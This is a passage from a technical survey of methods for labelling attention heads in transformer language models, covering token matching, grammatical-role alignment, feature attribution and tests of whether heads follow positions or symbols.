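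Oskin applied this to Mistral-7B, an open model with 1,024 heads, using passages from four novels, and excluded attention sinks. He also distinguished matches by length. In "He left the old house. An old man stood by the old", the final "old" has two earlier copies. The word "man" follows a one-token match ("old"), while "house" follows a two-token match ("the old"). The duplicate version counts the matching tokens up to and including the earlier copy.

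| Lift | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token after the match, all heads | 1.71 | 3.80 | 4.6 |
| Duplicate token, all heads | 1.72 | 3.80 | 5.6 |
| Token after the match, layer 18 head 0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 |
| Duplicate token, layer 15 head 21 | 16.3 | 100.0 | 124.3 |

So token identity matters even after controlling for distance, but a single matching token matters fairly little on average. Two matching tokens more than double the lift. The result barely changed when Oskin counted only tokens at least 65 places back, which is further evidence that nearness doesn't explain it. Of the 107 heads with a lift of at least 3 for one-token matches, 101 responded at least 1.5 times as strongly to longer matches. A score that checks only one token, like the one in the "lamp fox seven" example, can't distinguish one-token matches from longer ones.

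Lift also has a limitation: because it is a ratio, it can be high even when a head gives little attention to the tokens that follow a match. Layer 22 head 29 has a lift of 8.9 on tokens that follow a match of three or more, but tokens after a match of any length get only 4% of its attention (again leaving out sinks), compared with 51% in layer 18 head 0. Anyone using lift to label heads should report this share of attention as well.

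### When the matching tokens aren't the same

When a token has several earlier copies, an exact match doesn't determine which one a head will attend to. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that "the", or "New" as in "New York", can have many different successors even within one text. Longer matches narrow the choice, but don't always reduce it to one copy. Oskin tested a group of heads that read distant text against a rule that picks the earlier copy with the longest match. The heads and the rule picked the same copy about half the time. Oskin also looked at the disagreements in which copying from the heads' choice gave the model's own prediction. In about 80% of these, the copy the heads attended to shared no preceding token with the query. It usually came from the same scene, or concerned the same person or thing. This shows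 that something besides token identity affects the choice, but not that the heads ignore preceding tokens, since one would expect little overlap in cases where they didn't attend to the longest match.

A head can also match words by meaning when their tokens differ. Olsson and colleagues studied a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that looked like an ordinary induction head, scoring 0.85 on prefix matching with random tokens. They then gave the model the same sentence in English, French and German. In the later versions, the head attended to the word in an earlier version that matched the meaning of the next word. No fixed offset fits this pattern, because word order and the number of tokens differ between the languages, and an exact-token induction score would miss most of it.

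Another head in the same model scored 0.94 on random tokens but could also recognize categories. The researchers gave it lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a color with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of the head's attention from each colon went to the right places in earlier lines of the same type. Token matching is little help here because every query token is a colon, and every line contains one.

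Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches words by rhyme. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream". This is induction with a looser match. Because "dream" came before a line break and "gleam" sounds like "dream", a line break is likely to come next. An induction score doesn't count this attention, since "gleam" hadn't occurred before.

Pooling by vocabulary entry can also mislead. The head whose lists consisted mostly of places tends to connect places with things that don't belong to them, though the lists could suggest the opposite. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each said five named cities were in one country, when one of them was actually foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. They call this same-set suppression. A full table of pairs could show it, given enough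 data on each country and city, but the two ranked lists can't.

In another passage, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase about having a laugh, with a weight of 0.87. Neither a ranked list nor a table of pairs could explain this, because the reason isn't a general property of the word "a". The passage was about a trip to Zambia and mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head had attended from "a" to that name and written information about Zambia into the vector at "a". The later head was therefore attending from one African country to information about another.

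Luger and colleagues checked this by changing the country. With "Zambia" in place of "Ivory Coast", the weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and with Lusaka, Zambia's capital, it fell to 0.10. The median for the 51 other African countries was 0.27. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with almost anything lowered the weight considerably, so it is fairer to compare Zambia's 0.08 with 0.27 than with 0.87. That difference still supports their explanation, though it comes from only one passage.

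### Matching by internal features

One alternative to matching identical tokens is to match tokens that are related in specified ways. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that attend to one word and make a related word more likely, for relations such as "part of" and "used for". In a model with 384 heads, they found between 5 and 15 that represented each relation. But this method only tests relations the researcher thinks to include, and few would think to include "rhymes with".

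Query-key attribution starts from the model's internal vectors instead. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use a separately trained network to break each token's vector into features, which are directions that tend to correspond to something recognizable, such as "first name". Only a few are active on any one token. Because the attention score is a product of a query and a key, it splits into a sum with one term for each pair of features:

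s(i, j) = Σ_f Σ_g a_f(i) · a_g(j) · M(f, g) + remainder

Here a_f(i) is how active feature f is at the query token, a_g(j) is how active feature g is at the key token, and M(f, g) is how strongly the head's query and key matrices connect the two features. The remainder covers constant terms and anything the features don't capture.

In an invented example for the rhyme head, "ends in an ee sound" has an activity of 2 at the query token and "poetry" has 1. At the key token, "line break after an ee sound" has 3 and "line break" has 1.

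| Query feature | Key feature | Connection | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ends in an ee sound | line break after an ee sound | 0.5 | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 |
| ends in an ee sound | line break | 0.1 | 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| poetry | line break after an ee sound | 0 | 0 |
| poetry | line break | 0.3 | 1 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 |

Rhyme accounts for 3.0 of the total score of 3.5. We can label the cell by its largest pair of features, so that "gleam" attending to the line break after "dream" matches "seem" attending to the line break after "team" in another poem. When Luger and colleagues ran the actual calculation on "gleam", the top pair was about the vowel sound. For "Ivory" and "a", the top pair was an Ivory Coast feature and a Zambia feature.

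The method can also reveal more than one reason for an exact match. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", which looks like induction. Kamath and colleagues found that the heads involved attended to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally" in a selected group of heads, the model predicted common aunt names instead of "Sally". An induction score would have recorded a successful token match without showing why the heads attended to "Sally".

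Feature matching explains only the score before the softmax, while the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Rotary encoding makes the connection between two features change with the distance between tokens, which complicates the sum. Labeling by exact feature pair could also split one behavior into many. In the multiple-choice head, for example, different kinds of text activate different features, but the head's key matrix maps several of them to similar vectors.

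Matching features also leaves more room for wishful thinking than matching tokens, because a feature's name is somebody's interpretation, while token identity is a matter of fact. With Luger and colleagues' dictionary of ten million features, some pair will always rank highest. Changing the input and predicting the effect, as they did with Zambia, is a much better check than finding a plausible label.

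## What changes when words are matched by grammatical role?

The invented head that attends from the full stop to the subject looks erratic when words are matched by position or by token, but perfectly consistent when they are matched by grammatical role. To match by role, a researcher first labels single words or pairs of words, usually with a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence.

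### Shares by part of speech

The simplest labels for single words are parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For a given tag t, the share that Vig and Belinkov calculated for each GPT-2 head is

Share(t) = Σₓ Σᵢ Σⱼ α(i, j; x) · [token j has tag t] / Σₓ Σᵢ Σⱼ α(i, j; x)

The square bracket is 1 if token j has the tag and 0 otherwise. The calculation again leaves out attention to the first token, which averaged 57% of the total. Layer 9 head 0 gave 43% of its remaining attention to nouns, compared with 21% for the average head. For 13 of the 16 tags, at least one head gave more than twice the average share. The five heads that most favored proper nouns were all in the last three layers, and the five that most favored determiners (words like "the") were all in the first four.

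These shares don't show which noun a head attends to. A head that attends to the nearest noun could have the same share as one that attends to the subject.

Role matching is also hard to tell from token matching when the word class is small. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) trained GPT-2-sized models on normal and altered English. They found that heads specialized for function words when those words kept three properties they have in normal English, which are being frequent, predicting the grammar around them and standing at the edges of phrases. But their list of English function words has only 116 entries, so a researcher could probably find the same heads by looking for attention to those words.

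### Links between words

For pairs of words, researchers mostly use dependencies, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "Anna saw Ben.", both names depend on "saw", one as its subject and the other as its object. Here "saw" is the parent and the names are its dependents. (Linguists usually call the parent the head, which has nothing to do with attention heads.)

Vig and Belinkov's dependency alignment is the share of a head's attention that runs between words with such a link:

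DepAl = Σₓ Σᵢ Σⱼ α(i, j; x) · dep(i, j; x) / Σₓ Σᵢ Σⱼ α(i, j; x)

Here dep(i, j; x) is 1 if tokens i and j have a dependency link in sentence x, and 0 otherwise. In the version used below, either token can be the parent.

Suppose a head always attends to the previous token, and its input is "Yesterday Anna saw Ben." If we exclude attention to the first token, three pairs remain. "Saw" attends to "Anna" and "Ben" attends to "saw", and both pairs have a dependency link. The full stop attends to "Ben", and that pair has none. The head's dependency alignment is therefore 2/3, although its attention doesn't depend on grammar.

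### The case of layer 4 head 11

In GPT-2 small, layer 4 head 11 is the previous-token head with the lowest attention variability, 0.004. It also had the highest dependency alignment of all 144 heads, 0.42, so that ranking alone would make it look like the model's best syntax head.

The two results are compatible because 42% of neighboring tokens in the corpus have a dependency link. A head that attends only to the previous token will therefore score 0.42 whatever the sentence means. Vig and Belinkov noticed this because they had calculated both scores.

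The chance that two tokens are linked falls from 0.42 for neighbors to 0.07 at a distance of five tokens and 0.02 at ten. Across all the heads, dependency alignment had a correlation of −0.73 with the average distance of attention. Much of the ranking may therefore reflect how far each head attends.

Vig and Belinkov plotted a baseline, the proportion of all token pairs that have a link, but it ignores distance. A fairer baseline would multiply the head's share of attention at each distance by the chance of a link at that distance, then add up the results. A head that gives half its attention to the previous token and half to the token five back would score 0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.07, or about 0.25, by chance. For layer 4 head 11, the expected score is about 0.42, so distance alone accounts for its score. A head that attended only five tokens back and scored 0.30, where chance would give 0.07,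 would rank lower but provide much better evidence of syntax.

### Guessing the best fixed offset

The usual remedy is similar but treats each grammatical relation separately. The researcher finds the most common offset between the two related words and measures how often a rule that always guesses this offset is right. In "bought the house", for example, the verb is two places before its object. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) used newspaper text in which always guessing "two places back" finds an object's verb 40% of the time. A head's accuracy is how often its largest weight falls on the correct word, and it has to be higher than the rule's accuracy.

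Clark and colleagues tested the 144 heads of the smaller BERT. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, tested the 48 heads in the part of a translation model that reads the English source text. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, tested the larger BERT, which has 384 heads. For each relation, the table gives the percentage accuracy of the best head, then that of the fixed-offset rule. The translation figures are for an English–Russian model, in whichever direction of the relation the head did better.

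| Relation | Smaller BERT | Translation model | Larger BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and object | 86.8 / 40.0 | 78 / 41 | 86.4 / 40.5 |
| Noun and determiner | 94.3 / 51.7 | not tested | 96.3 / 56.7 |
| Verb and subject | 58.5 / 45.5 | 52 / 35 | 60.7 / 40.4 |
| Noun and adjective | 75.6 / 68.3 | 82 / 72 | 84.0 / 78.7 |
| Adverb and the word it modifies | 48.8 / 40.2 | 52 / 46 | 62.6 / 57.6 |

In all three studies, the best heads beat the rule by a wide margin for objects, a moderate one for subjects, and only a narrow one for adjectives and adverbs. For compound nouns, Clark and colleagues' best head scored 70.4 and the rule scored 70.2.

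Voita and colleagues called a head syntactic if its accuracy was at least 10% higher than the rule's. This could mean 10% of the rule's accuracy or ten percentage points. The adverb head, which scored 52% against the rule's 46%, passes only on the first reading.

A head that follows grammar may still beat a positional rule by only a narrow margin. Head 4-10, in Clark and colleagues' numbering, scored 82.5 on passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was sold", where guessing the next word scores 40.5, so it does more than attend to the next word. It was also the best head for compound nouns, adjectives and ordinary auxiliaries, such as "has" in "has left", but it beat the next-word guess there by only 0.2, 7.3 and 9.6 points. The parent is usually the next word in all three relations. Compound nouns and adjectives are therefore poor test cases, because grammar and position usually pick the same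 word.

A wide margin over a fixed offset also does not prove that a head follows grammar. In "the old house", a head could find "house", the parent of "the", by attending to the nearest noun on the right. That rule needs only parts of speech and word order, and it would surely beat a fixed offset. None of the three studies used it as a baseline for grammatical relations.

Clark and colleagues used stronger baselines for coreference, where a phrase such as "the company" refers back to something mentioned earlier. Picking the nearest earlier mention was right 27% of the time, and picking the nearest one with the same main word was right 52%. Their best head scored 65%, so neither nearness nor a matching word fully explains its accuracy. A simple set of hand-written rules scored 69%.

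These successes are limited to particular relations. Across all relations, Clark and colleagues' best single head scored 34.5, compared with 26.3 for always guessing the next word. Htut and colleagues built whole sentence trees from the attention of single heads, and these trees were only slightly better than one that links each word to the next.

Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) use another common score in *The heads hypothesis*. They divide a head's average attention to the words in a given role by its average attention to all the words in the text. If a head gives 0.4 of its attention to the one relevant word in a 20-token text, its average attention per token is 1/20, or 0.05, so the score is 0.4 / 0.05, or 8. They also test whether the mean score is reliably above a threshold, because they found that a few unusual sentences can inflate an average. The score doesn't correct for distance,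 though, so a previous-token head could pass the test for any relation that usually holds between neighboring words.

### What the labels assume

Matching words by grammatical role depends on a theory of grammar, and a head can be consistent without following that theory. *Universal Dependencies According to BERT* (Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček, 2020) compared BERT's attention with a widely used annotation scheme. In "cat is an animal", the scheme makes "animal" the parent of "cat", but BERT's attention fitted better with "is" as the parent. Changing the scheme on this and two other points raised the accuracy for subjects, using four heads together, from 70.1% to 76.0% without any change to the model.

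Clark and colleagues made a similar choice for possessives. They counted the best head as correct when it picked out the "'s", even though their annotation doesn't treat the "'s" as the dependent.

Annotation also complicates comparisons between languages. Mareček and Rosa built phrase trees from the attention of translation models and found that they agreed less with the standard trees for English (a score of about 33 out of 100) than for German (about 43). They attribute most of the gap to the different shape of the standard English trees, since the trees built from attention looked similar in all the languages. The baseline is also lower for English (27) than for German (35), so the gain over the baseline differs much less than the raw scores.

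The source of the labels matters too. Clark et al. and Htut et al. used text annotated by people. Voita et al. and Vig and Belinkov used automatic parsers, so a parser's mistake can count against a head that attended to the right word.

Parsers also label words, while heads attend between tokens, which may be only pieces of words. Clark and colleagues add up the attention to a word's pieces and average the attention from them, which keeps each row's total at 1. This can change which word receives the most attention. If a verb gives 0.2 to each of the three pieces of "Dursley" and 0.35 to "cat", its largest single weight is on "cat", but "Dursley" as a whole gets 0.6. Vig and Belinkov instead copy each word's labels to all its pieces.

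A head may cover only part of a relation. Limisiewicz and colleagues found one BERT head that links an adjective to its noun when the noun is at most two places away, and another that does so when the noun is further away, as in "a stable, green economy". Each head looks mediocre when scored on all adjectives, so describing it well requires both role and distance. Averaging up to four heads raised accuracy from 62.7% to 76.0% for the relation from verbs to their subjects.

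Results for one language may not carry over to another. In a multilingual BERT, the same method averaged 73.2% for English, compared with 52.8% for the fixed-offset rule. For Korean, it scored 32.4%, below the rule's 41.8%.

### Moving the word that matters

Recent studies go further than using a baseline by changing the sentences so that a word's position no longer indicates its role. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help a model work out the meaning of an ambiguous word. "Lamb" is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb", so a useful head might attend from "lamb" to the word before it. They studied two Pythia models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters.

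In the smaller model, layer 3 head 2 gave the informative word an average weight of 0.76. But that word always came directly before the noun, so a previous-token head would also give it a high weight. Rivière and Trott first compared the head's attention to the informative word with its attention to previous tokens in general. Head 2 was the only head in its layer that still passed this test at the end of training.

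Then they inserted a phrase with little meaning, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head 2 now attended mostly to "of", while layer 3 head 1 still attended to "friendly", so the subtraction had given the wrong head. The subtraction tests whether a head attends to the previous token more strongly here than elsewhere, which can be true of a previous-token head whose strength varies between words.

Rivière and Trott also changed the part of speech of the informative word, as in "He swung the bat". In the small model, mostly different heads attended to it. In the larger one, some heads passed both tests, including heads 7 and 14 in layer 1. It is still unclear whether these should be called "disambiguation heads", because Rivière and Trott didn't test unambiguous nouns. The same heads might attend from "pork" to "marinated", which would mean they find modifiers whether or not the noun is ambiguous.

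The bias toward nearby words also affects methods that don't use attention. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are simple functions, to recover grammatical links from a model's internal vectors. The probes tended to link words that were close together. They missed far more subjects when adverbs separated the subject from its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves".

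### Roles the model may not use

A head that passes a position control may still have little effect on the model's output. When Rivière and Trott disabled the attention of the heads they had found, the small model's representations of word meaning matched human judgments noticeably less well. In the larger model, the effect was about one-thirtieth as large, and it was absent in the layer that best matched the judgments.

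Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested four heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had identified as attending from verbs to their subjects. Those heads had passed Voita and colleagues' 10% rule. The test sentences had openings like "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" fits the subject and "made" fits the other noun. Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend from the verb only to "bed". They measured the result on a scale where 1 means the model's preference matches a sentence with only "flower", and 0 means it matches one with only "bed".

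The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the flower as the subject. Redirecting four random heads had a larger effect than redirecting the syntax heads in 12% of simulations, which is too often to show that the syntax heads are special. On a second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, random heads had a larger effect in only 3.5%. The test used 48 sentences with one structure, but it shows that a head can track a role that the model can largely recover without it. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) describes heads in a translation model that attend strongly to relevant context words but aren't crucial for using them, probably because other heads do the same.

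One can also start from the effect and look for the heads that cause it. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) used activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. They compared sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", which can end there, with "The man knows that the teacher liked", which still needs an object. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the same three heads stood out across seven such constructions. To control for position, they also tested sentences about capital cities with a similar distance between the relevant words, and found a different pattern.

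Boosting the three heads also improved accuracy on subject–verb agreement when another noun came between the subject and verb, so the heads may have a broader role than the one the researchers were looking for. Kumon and Yanaka found no shared set of heads for words like "any", which need a negative or similar context.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) used patching to find heads involved in verb agreement in 29 languages. It then measured how much of each head's attention went to the subject pronoun, the verb's infinitive and everything else. For many heads, these shares were similar in different languages. But every prompt followed one template, adapted to each language. In the English version, the infinitive came early and the pronoun came just before the verb. The template kept positions aligned for patching, so the similar shares could partly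 reflect similar positions.

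## How can one test whether a head follows positions or tokens?

Heads P and T looked identical on "Anna saw Ben." and differed only when the words were rearranged. Urrutia and colleagues defined precisely what it means for a head to follow positions or tokens, proved that a head can't fully do both unless its attention is uniform, and developed scores they could compute for every head in a model.

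### Moving vectors between places

A head's score for an earlier token can depend on both the token's vector and its position. To separate the two, we define a(k, j) as the score the head would compute between the last token and token k's vector if that vector were at position j. On the real input, each vector is at its own position, so the head computes only a(1, 1), a(2, 2) and so on. The other values are the scores it would compute if someone rearranged the vectors just before the head read them, without moving the query token.

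A head acts positionally on an input if a(k, j) is the same for every k. Rearranging the vectors then leaves the score at each place unchanged, or "invariant". A head acts symbolically if a(k, j) is the same for every j, so that each score travels with its vector. The technical term for this is "equivariant". For the full stop in "Anna saw Ben.", the scores of our two invented heads are as follows, with P's first and T's second:

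| Vector | At place 1 | At place 2 | At place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna" | 1.79 / 1.79 | 0 / 1.79 | 0 / 1.79 |
| "saw" | 1.79 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| "Ben" | 1.79 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The real input shows only the diagonal, which runs 1.79, 0, 0 for both heads.

The definitions, like attention variability, don't distinguish absolute index from offset. "Symbolic" also covers more than heads that follow a token's identity. In later layers, the vector at "Anna" may encode that she is the subject, and a head that attends based on this information would also count as symbolic.

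The labels "positional" and "symbolic" each describe how a head acts on a particular input. If all the key vectors are alike, any rotary head acts positionally, because its scores can depend only on position. A head whose score has no position term acts symbolically on every input.

### Why a focused head can't be both

The exclusion theorem puts a limit on how much a head's scores can vary when it is close to both definitions. Let D_pos be the average of (a(k, j) − a(j, j))² over all pairs of earlier places j and k. It measures how much the score at a place changes when a different vector stands there. Let D_sym be the average of (a(j, k) − a(j, j))², which measures how much a vector's score changes when it moves. Then

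variance of the actual scores ≤ D_pos + D_sym

The proof uses the fact that the variance of a set of numbers is half the average squared difference between two of them picked at random. For two random tokens, j and k, we can get from the actual score a(j, j) to the actual score a(k, k) in two steps. First we put vector k at place j, which changes the score to a(k, j). Then we move that vector to its own place, which changes the score to a(k, k). The first step changes only the vector, so the average squared change in score is D_pos. The second changes only the place, so the average squared change is D_sym. The square of a sum of two numbers is at most twice the sum of their squares, and this factor of two cancels the half, so the variance of the actual scores is at most D_pos + D_sym.

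If a head is exactly positional and exactly symbolic, D_pos and D_sym are both zero. All its scores are then equal, so it spreads its attention evenly over the earlier tokens. Head P has a variance of 0.71, a D_pos of 0 and a D_sym of 1.43, so the inequality holds by a wide margin.

The theorem is weaker than it seems for heads that only come close to meeting both definitions, at least on long inputs. Suppose a head gives one of 1,000 earlier tokens a score of 10 and the rest a score of 0. The variance is only 0.1, because 999 of the scores are identical, but the softmax puts 96% of the attention on that one token. A small variance therefore doesn't guarantee nearly uniform attention when there are many tokens. The theorem also allows a head to be neither positional nor symbolic.

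### Tasks that need one kind of head

Urrutia and colleagues also designed tasks that only one kind of head can solve. In the index task, the input is a list of symbols followed by a number, and the model has to output the symbol at that position. A one-layer model whose head acts symbolically will fail because its output stays the same when the earlier symbols are reordered, while the correct answer changes.

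A positional head can solve the task with a single rotary angle θ. It works like the previous-token mechanism that Barbero and colleagues described, except that the query for the number j lines up with the key at position j. The score at position i is then cos(θ(j − i)), which is highest at i = j. The angle must be small enough that the rotation doesn't complete a full circle within the text, or a second position would score just as high.

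In the retrieval task, the input is a list of symbol–number pairs followed by one of the symbols, and the model has to return the matching pair. A head that ignores position can solve this, but a positional head can't, because swapping the right pair with another moves the answer but not the head's attention. This proof assumes that the model outputs the token with the most attention. Urrutia and colleagues give a contrived counterexample in which a complicated calculation after the head still finds the answer.

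In a third task, partial induction, the symbol can occur more than once, and the head must find the last pair that contains it. The head has to use the symbol to find the candidates and the position to choose between them, so neither a purely positional nor a purely symbolic head can solve the task. Two rotary angles, one zero and one small, are enough.

To see whether training finds these solutions, Urrutia and colleagues trained models with one layer, one head and one rotary angle on lists of 32 tokens. They used ten angles, from zero to a full turn over the whole text. The smallest angles were unsuitable for the index task and the largest were unsuitable for retrieval. Only the angle differed between the models, so this is good evidence that the angle limits what a head can learn.

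When the angle was too small, the index models did worst on answers in the middle of the list. A token in the middle has close neighbours on both sides, and slow rotation makes neighbours hard to distinguish. In the simplest version of the positional solution, with a half turn over 32 places, the right token gets a weight of about 0.065 at either end and 0.043 in the middle. Retrieval models with too large an angle did best in the middle. Urrutia and colleagues compare the index result to "lost in the middle", the finding that language models often overlook information halfway through a long prompt, but we can't conclude from a model with one head and one angle that the cause is the same.

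### From definitions to scores

Heads in real models rarely meet either definition exactly, so Urrutia and colleagues measure how close they come. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the text into blocks and record the average attention, d, that the last token gives to each block.
2. Swap two blocks, i and j, run the model on the new text, and record the averages at the same two places again.
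3. Compare the two averages before and after the swap using cosine similarity. Comparing them in the same order gives the positional score, and reversing the order of the "before" pair gives the symbolic score.
4. Repeat this for other swaps and take a weighted average of each score.

The weight of a swap is exp(|dᵢ − dⱼ| / τ), divided by the sum of this quantity over all swaps. The swaps with the largest differences count most, because swapping two blocks that get equal attention reveals nothing.

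Suppose the two blocks have averages of 0.6 and 0.1 before the swap:

| After the swap | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.1) | 1 | 0.32 |
| (0.1, 0.6) | 0.32 | 1 |
| (0.35, 0.35) | 0.81 | 0.81 |

In the first row, attention stayed in place, and in the second it moved with the blocks. The third row could come from a head that responds about equally to position and token. Uniform attention before and after the swap would give 1 on both scores, so a head with two high scores may be unfocused or may respond to both.

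The low score in the first two rows is 0.32 rather than zero because attention weights are never negative. A perfectly positional head with averages of a and b has a symbolic score of 2ab / (a² + b²). If it gives one block twice as much attention as the other, its score is 0.8, even though it isn't symbolic at all. Comparing the scores of two heads is therefore only fair if they are about equally focused.

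For the same reason, at least one of the two scores is 0.71 or higher on any single swap. When the outcome lies between "unchanged" and "reversed", moving it closer to one lowers the score for the other. The way the scores are calculated therefore produces some negative correlation between them, so finding one in a real model supports the exclusion theorem less than Urrutia and colleagues suggest.

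Cosine similarity ignores overall scale, so a head whose average attention weights fall from (0.6, 0.1) to (0.06, 0.01) still gets a perfect positional score of 1, even though nine tenths of that attention has moved elsewhere.

The weighting depends on τ, but Urrutia and colleagues don't give its value. If a six-token block gets all of a head's attention, its average attention is only about 0.17. A swap that moves all the attention would therefore count only 1.2 times as much as one that moves none if τ = 1, but millions of times as much if τ = 0.01.

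### What the scores show in Gemma

Urrutia and colleagues applied the scores to gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model with 26 layers of eight heads each. The prompt listed 256 people and their favourite colours, one per line, and ended with a question about one person's colour. Each line was a block. They picked nine evenly spaced lines, swapped lines among them, and asked about each of the nine in turn.

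Heads in early layers mostly had high positional scores, while those in late layers tended to be symbolic. Notes on the conference version, *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention in Transformers*, report a median positional score of 0.83 in the first 13 layers and 0.56 in the last 13, with a correlation of −0.91 between the positional and symbolic scores. The difference between layers is more informative than the correlation, which partly follows from how the scores are defined.

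The balance also depended on which person's colour the model had to find. Symbolic behaviour dominated for the first person in the list, and positional behaviour gradually took over for people nearer the end. A general preference for recent text could produce this shift. It would favour neither of two distant lines by much, so the names would determine the choice between them, but it would favour a line near the end over almost all the others.

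This setup reveals little about previous-token heads. The model answers from the end of the prompt, where the previous token belongs to the answer's fixed wording rather than the list. A previous-token head's scores would come from whatever little attention it gave the 256 lines.

### Rotary frequencies

A rotary head's score is a sum with one term for each rotation speed, or frequency. Urrutia and colleagues treated each term as a small head and calculated its two scores. Each head in Gemma has 128 terms. The fastest completes a turn in about six tokens, one in the middle takes about 630, and the slowest takes more than 50,000.

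The slow terms behaved symbolically and the moderately fast terms positionally, which matches what Barbero and colleagues saw in individual heads. The fastest terms often scored high on both, which Urrutia and colleagues interpret as uniform attention. The block averages may contribute to these high scores. A line such as "Alice likes the color Red" is about six tokens long, so the fastest rotation completes roughly one turn per line, and averaging would hide a strong preference for particular places within a line.

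Layer 12 head 0 is an example of the mixed case in the third row of the table. It has fairly high positional and symbolic scores without being uniform overall. Most of the size of its key vectors is in the slowest terms, which accounts for the symbolic score, but a good deal is spread over the intermediate terms, which accounts for the positional score.

Other studies have found broadly the same division. *Chimera* (2026), a paper on image generation, first examined a language model, Qwen3-4B, for heads whose attention peaks exactly a given number of tokens back. It found that these heads select nearby positions mainly through the fast terms. *FASA* (2026), a paper on making attention more efficient, found that a small set of frequencies accounts for most of the selection by content. The rest mainly add patterns that don't depend on content, such as a preference for recent tokens.

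Whether a rotation counts as "fast" depends on the distance a head covers. In a one-head model trained on artificial data, *AdaRoPE* (2026) found that the useful frequencies change with the size of the window the head has to search. The index task suggests that this is because the rotation has to separate neighbouring positions without coming full circle inside the window. A head that covers 1,000 tokens therefore needs a much slower rotation than one that covers ten. So a head's frequencies give a useful hint about its behaviour, but no single cut-off separates positional heads from symbolic ones.

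### Watching the two kinds of head form

*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, a follow-up from May 2026 by an overlapping team, tracked the scores during training, using two tasks with the same structure. In the number task, the last token is the number of places to go back. If the token there is another number, the model goes back that many places, and repeats this until it reaches a letter. In the letter task, each token is a pair of characters, and the second character of one pair is the first character of the next pair to visit. The chain ends at a pair that contains a number. Both tasks take between one and four steps.

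The study trained one model per task, each with 12 layers and one head per layer, on 432,000 sequences of 17 tokens. It measured attention to individual tokens instead of block averages.

Both scores started high in every head, because an untrained head attends almost uniformly. During training the heads became "pure", meaning that one score was high and the other low. Accuracy reached its maximum once the heads were pure. The model for the number task used positional heads to take the steps and symbolic heads to carry the answer through the remaining layers. The model for the letter task used only symbolic heads.

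The order of learning fits this account. The model learned one-step number puzzles first, then those with two, three and four steps, as more positional heads formed. It learned letter puzzles of every length at about the same time, when the last layer's head became symbolic. But this shows only that the gains in accuracy coincided with the changes in the heads in two training runs. The study didn't test whether accuracy would suffer if a head were prevented from becoming pure.

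As expected, the frequencies differed between the two models. In the number model, the average frequency was between 0.87 and 1 radian per token in the first four layers, 0.27 in the fifth, and about 0.005 in the other seven. In the letter model, it was 0.09 in the first layer and between 0.003 and 0.012 in the other layers.

### Longer inputs

The follow-up then lengthened the sequences by adding tokens before the part that contains the answer. The answer stayed the same distance from the end, so neither task became harder in principle. The letter model remained more than 90% accurate up to 850 tokens, about 50 times the training length. The number model could handle almost no extra length.

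The study explains this with discrepancy, its term for the gap between a head's highest score and its second highest. When the gap is tiny, the head can't reliably pick out the right token. For the study's theoretical version of the positional head, the gap is at most 2π²/n² on an input of n tokens, because two places must have almost the same rotation. If we mark on a circle how far the rotation has turned after 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n tokens, we get n + 1 marks. If we then divide the circle into n equal arcs, at least two marks must share an arc.

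The symbolic head faces a different limit. Its letters sit at equal angles ω around a circle, and the rotation θ gradually shifts them, so the gap is at most 1 − cos(ω − nθ). With eight letters and θ = 0.0027, a frequency from the trained letter model, the limits are:

| Tokens | Positional head | Symbolic head |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.068 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.13 |

The theory predicts which model handles long inputs better, but not how long an input that model can handle. The symbolic limit reaches zero at about 290 tokens, yet the trained letter model still performed well at 850. The trained model must be doing something that the theoretical head doesn't, perhaps combining several frequencies.

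The study also gave one-step versions of the tasks to three commercial models with their reasoning modes turned off. These are the percentages of correct answers, with the number task first and the letter task second:

| Tokens | GPT 5.4 | GPT 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98 / 96 | 55 / 87 | 40 / 92 |
| 32 | 45 / 99 | 23 / 96 | 15 / 88 |
| 100 | 8 / 85 | 7 / 66 | 6 / 86 |
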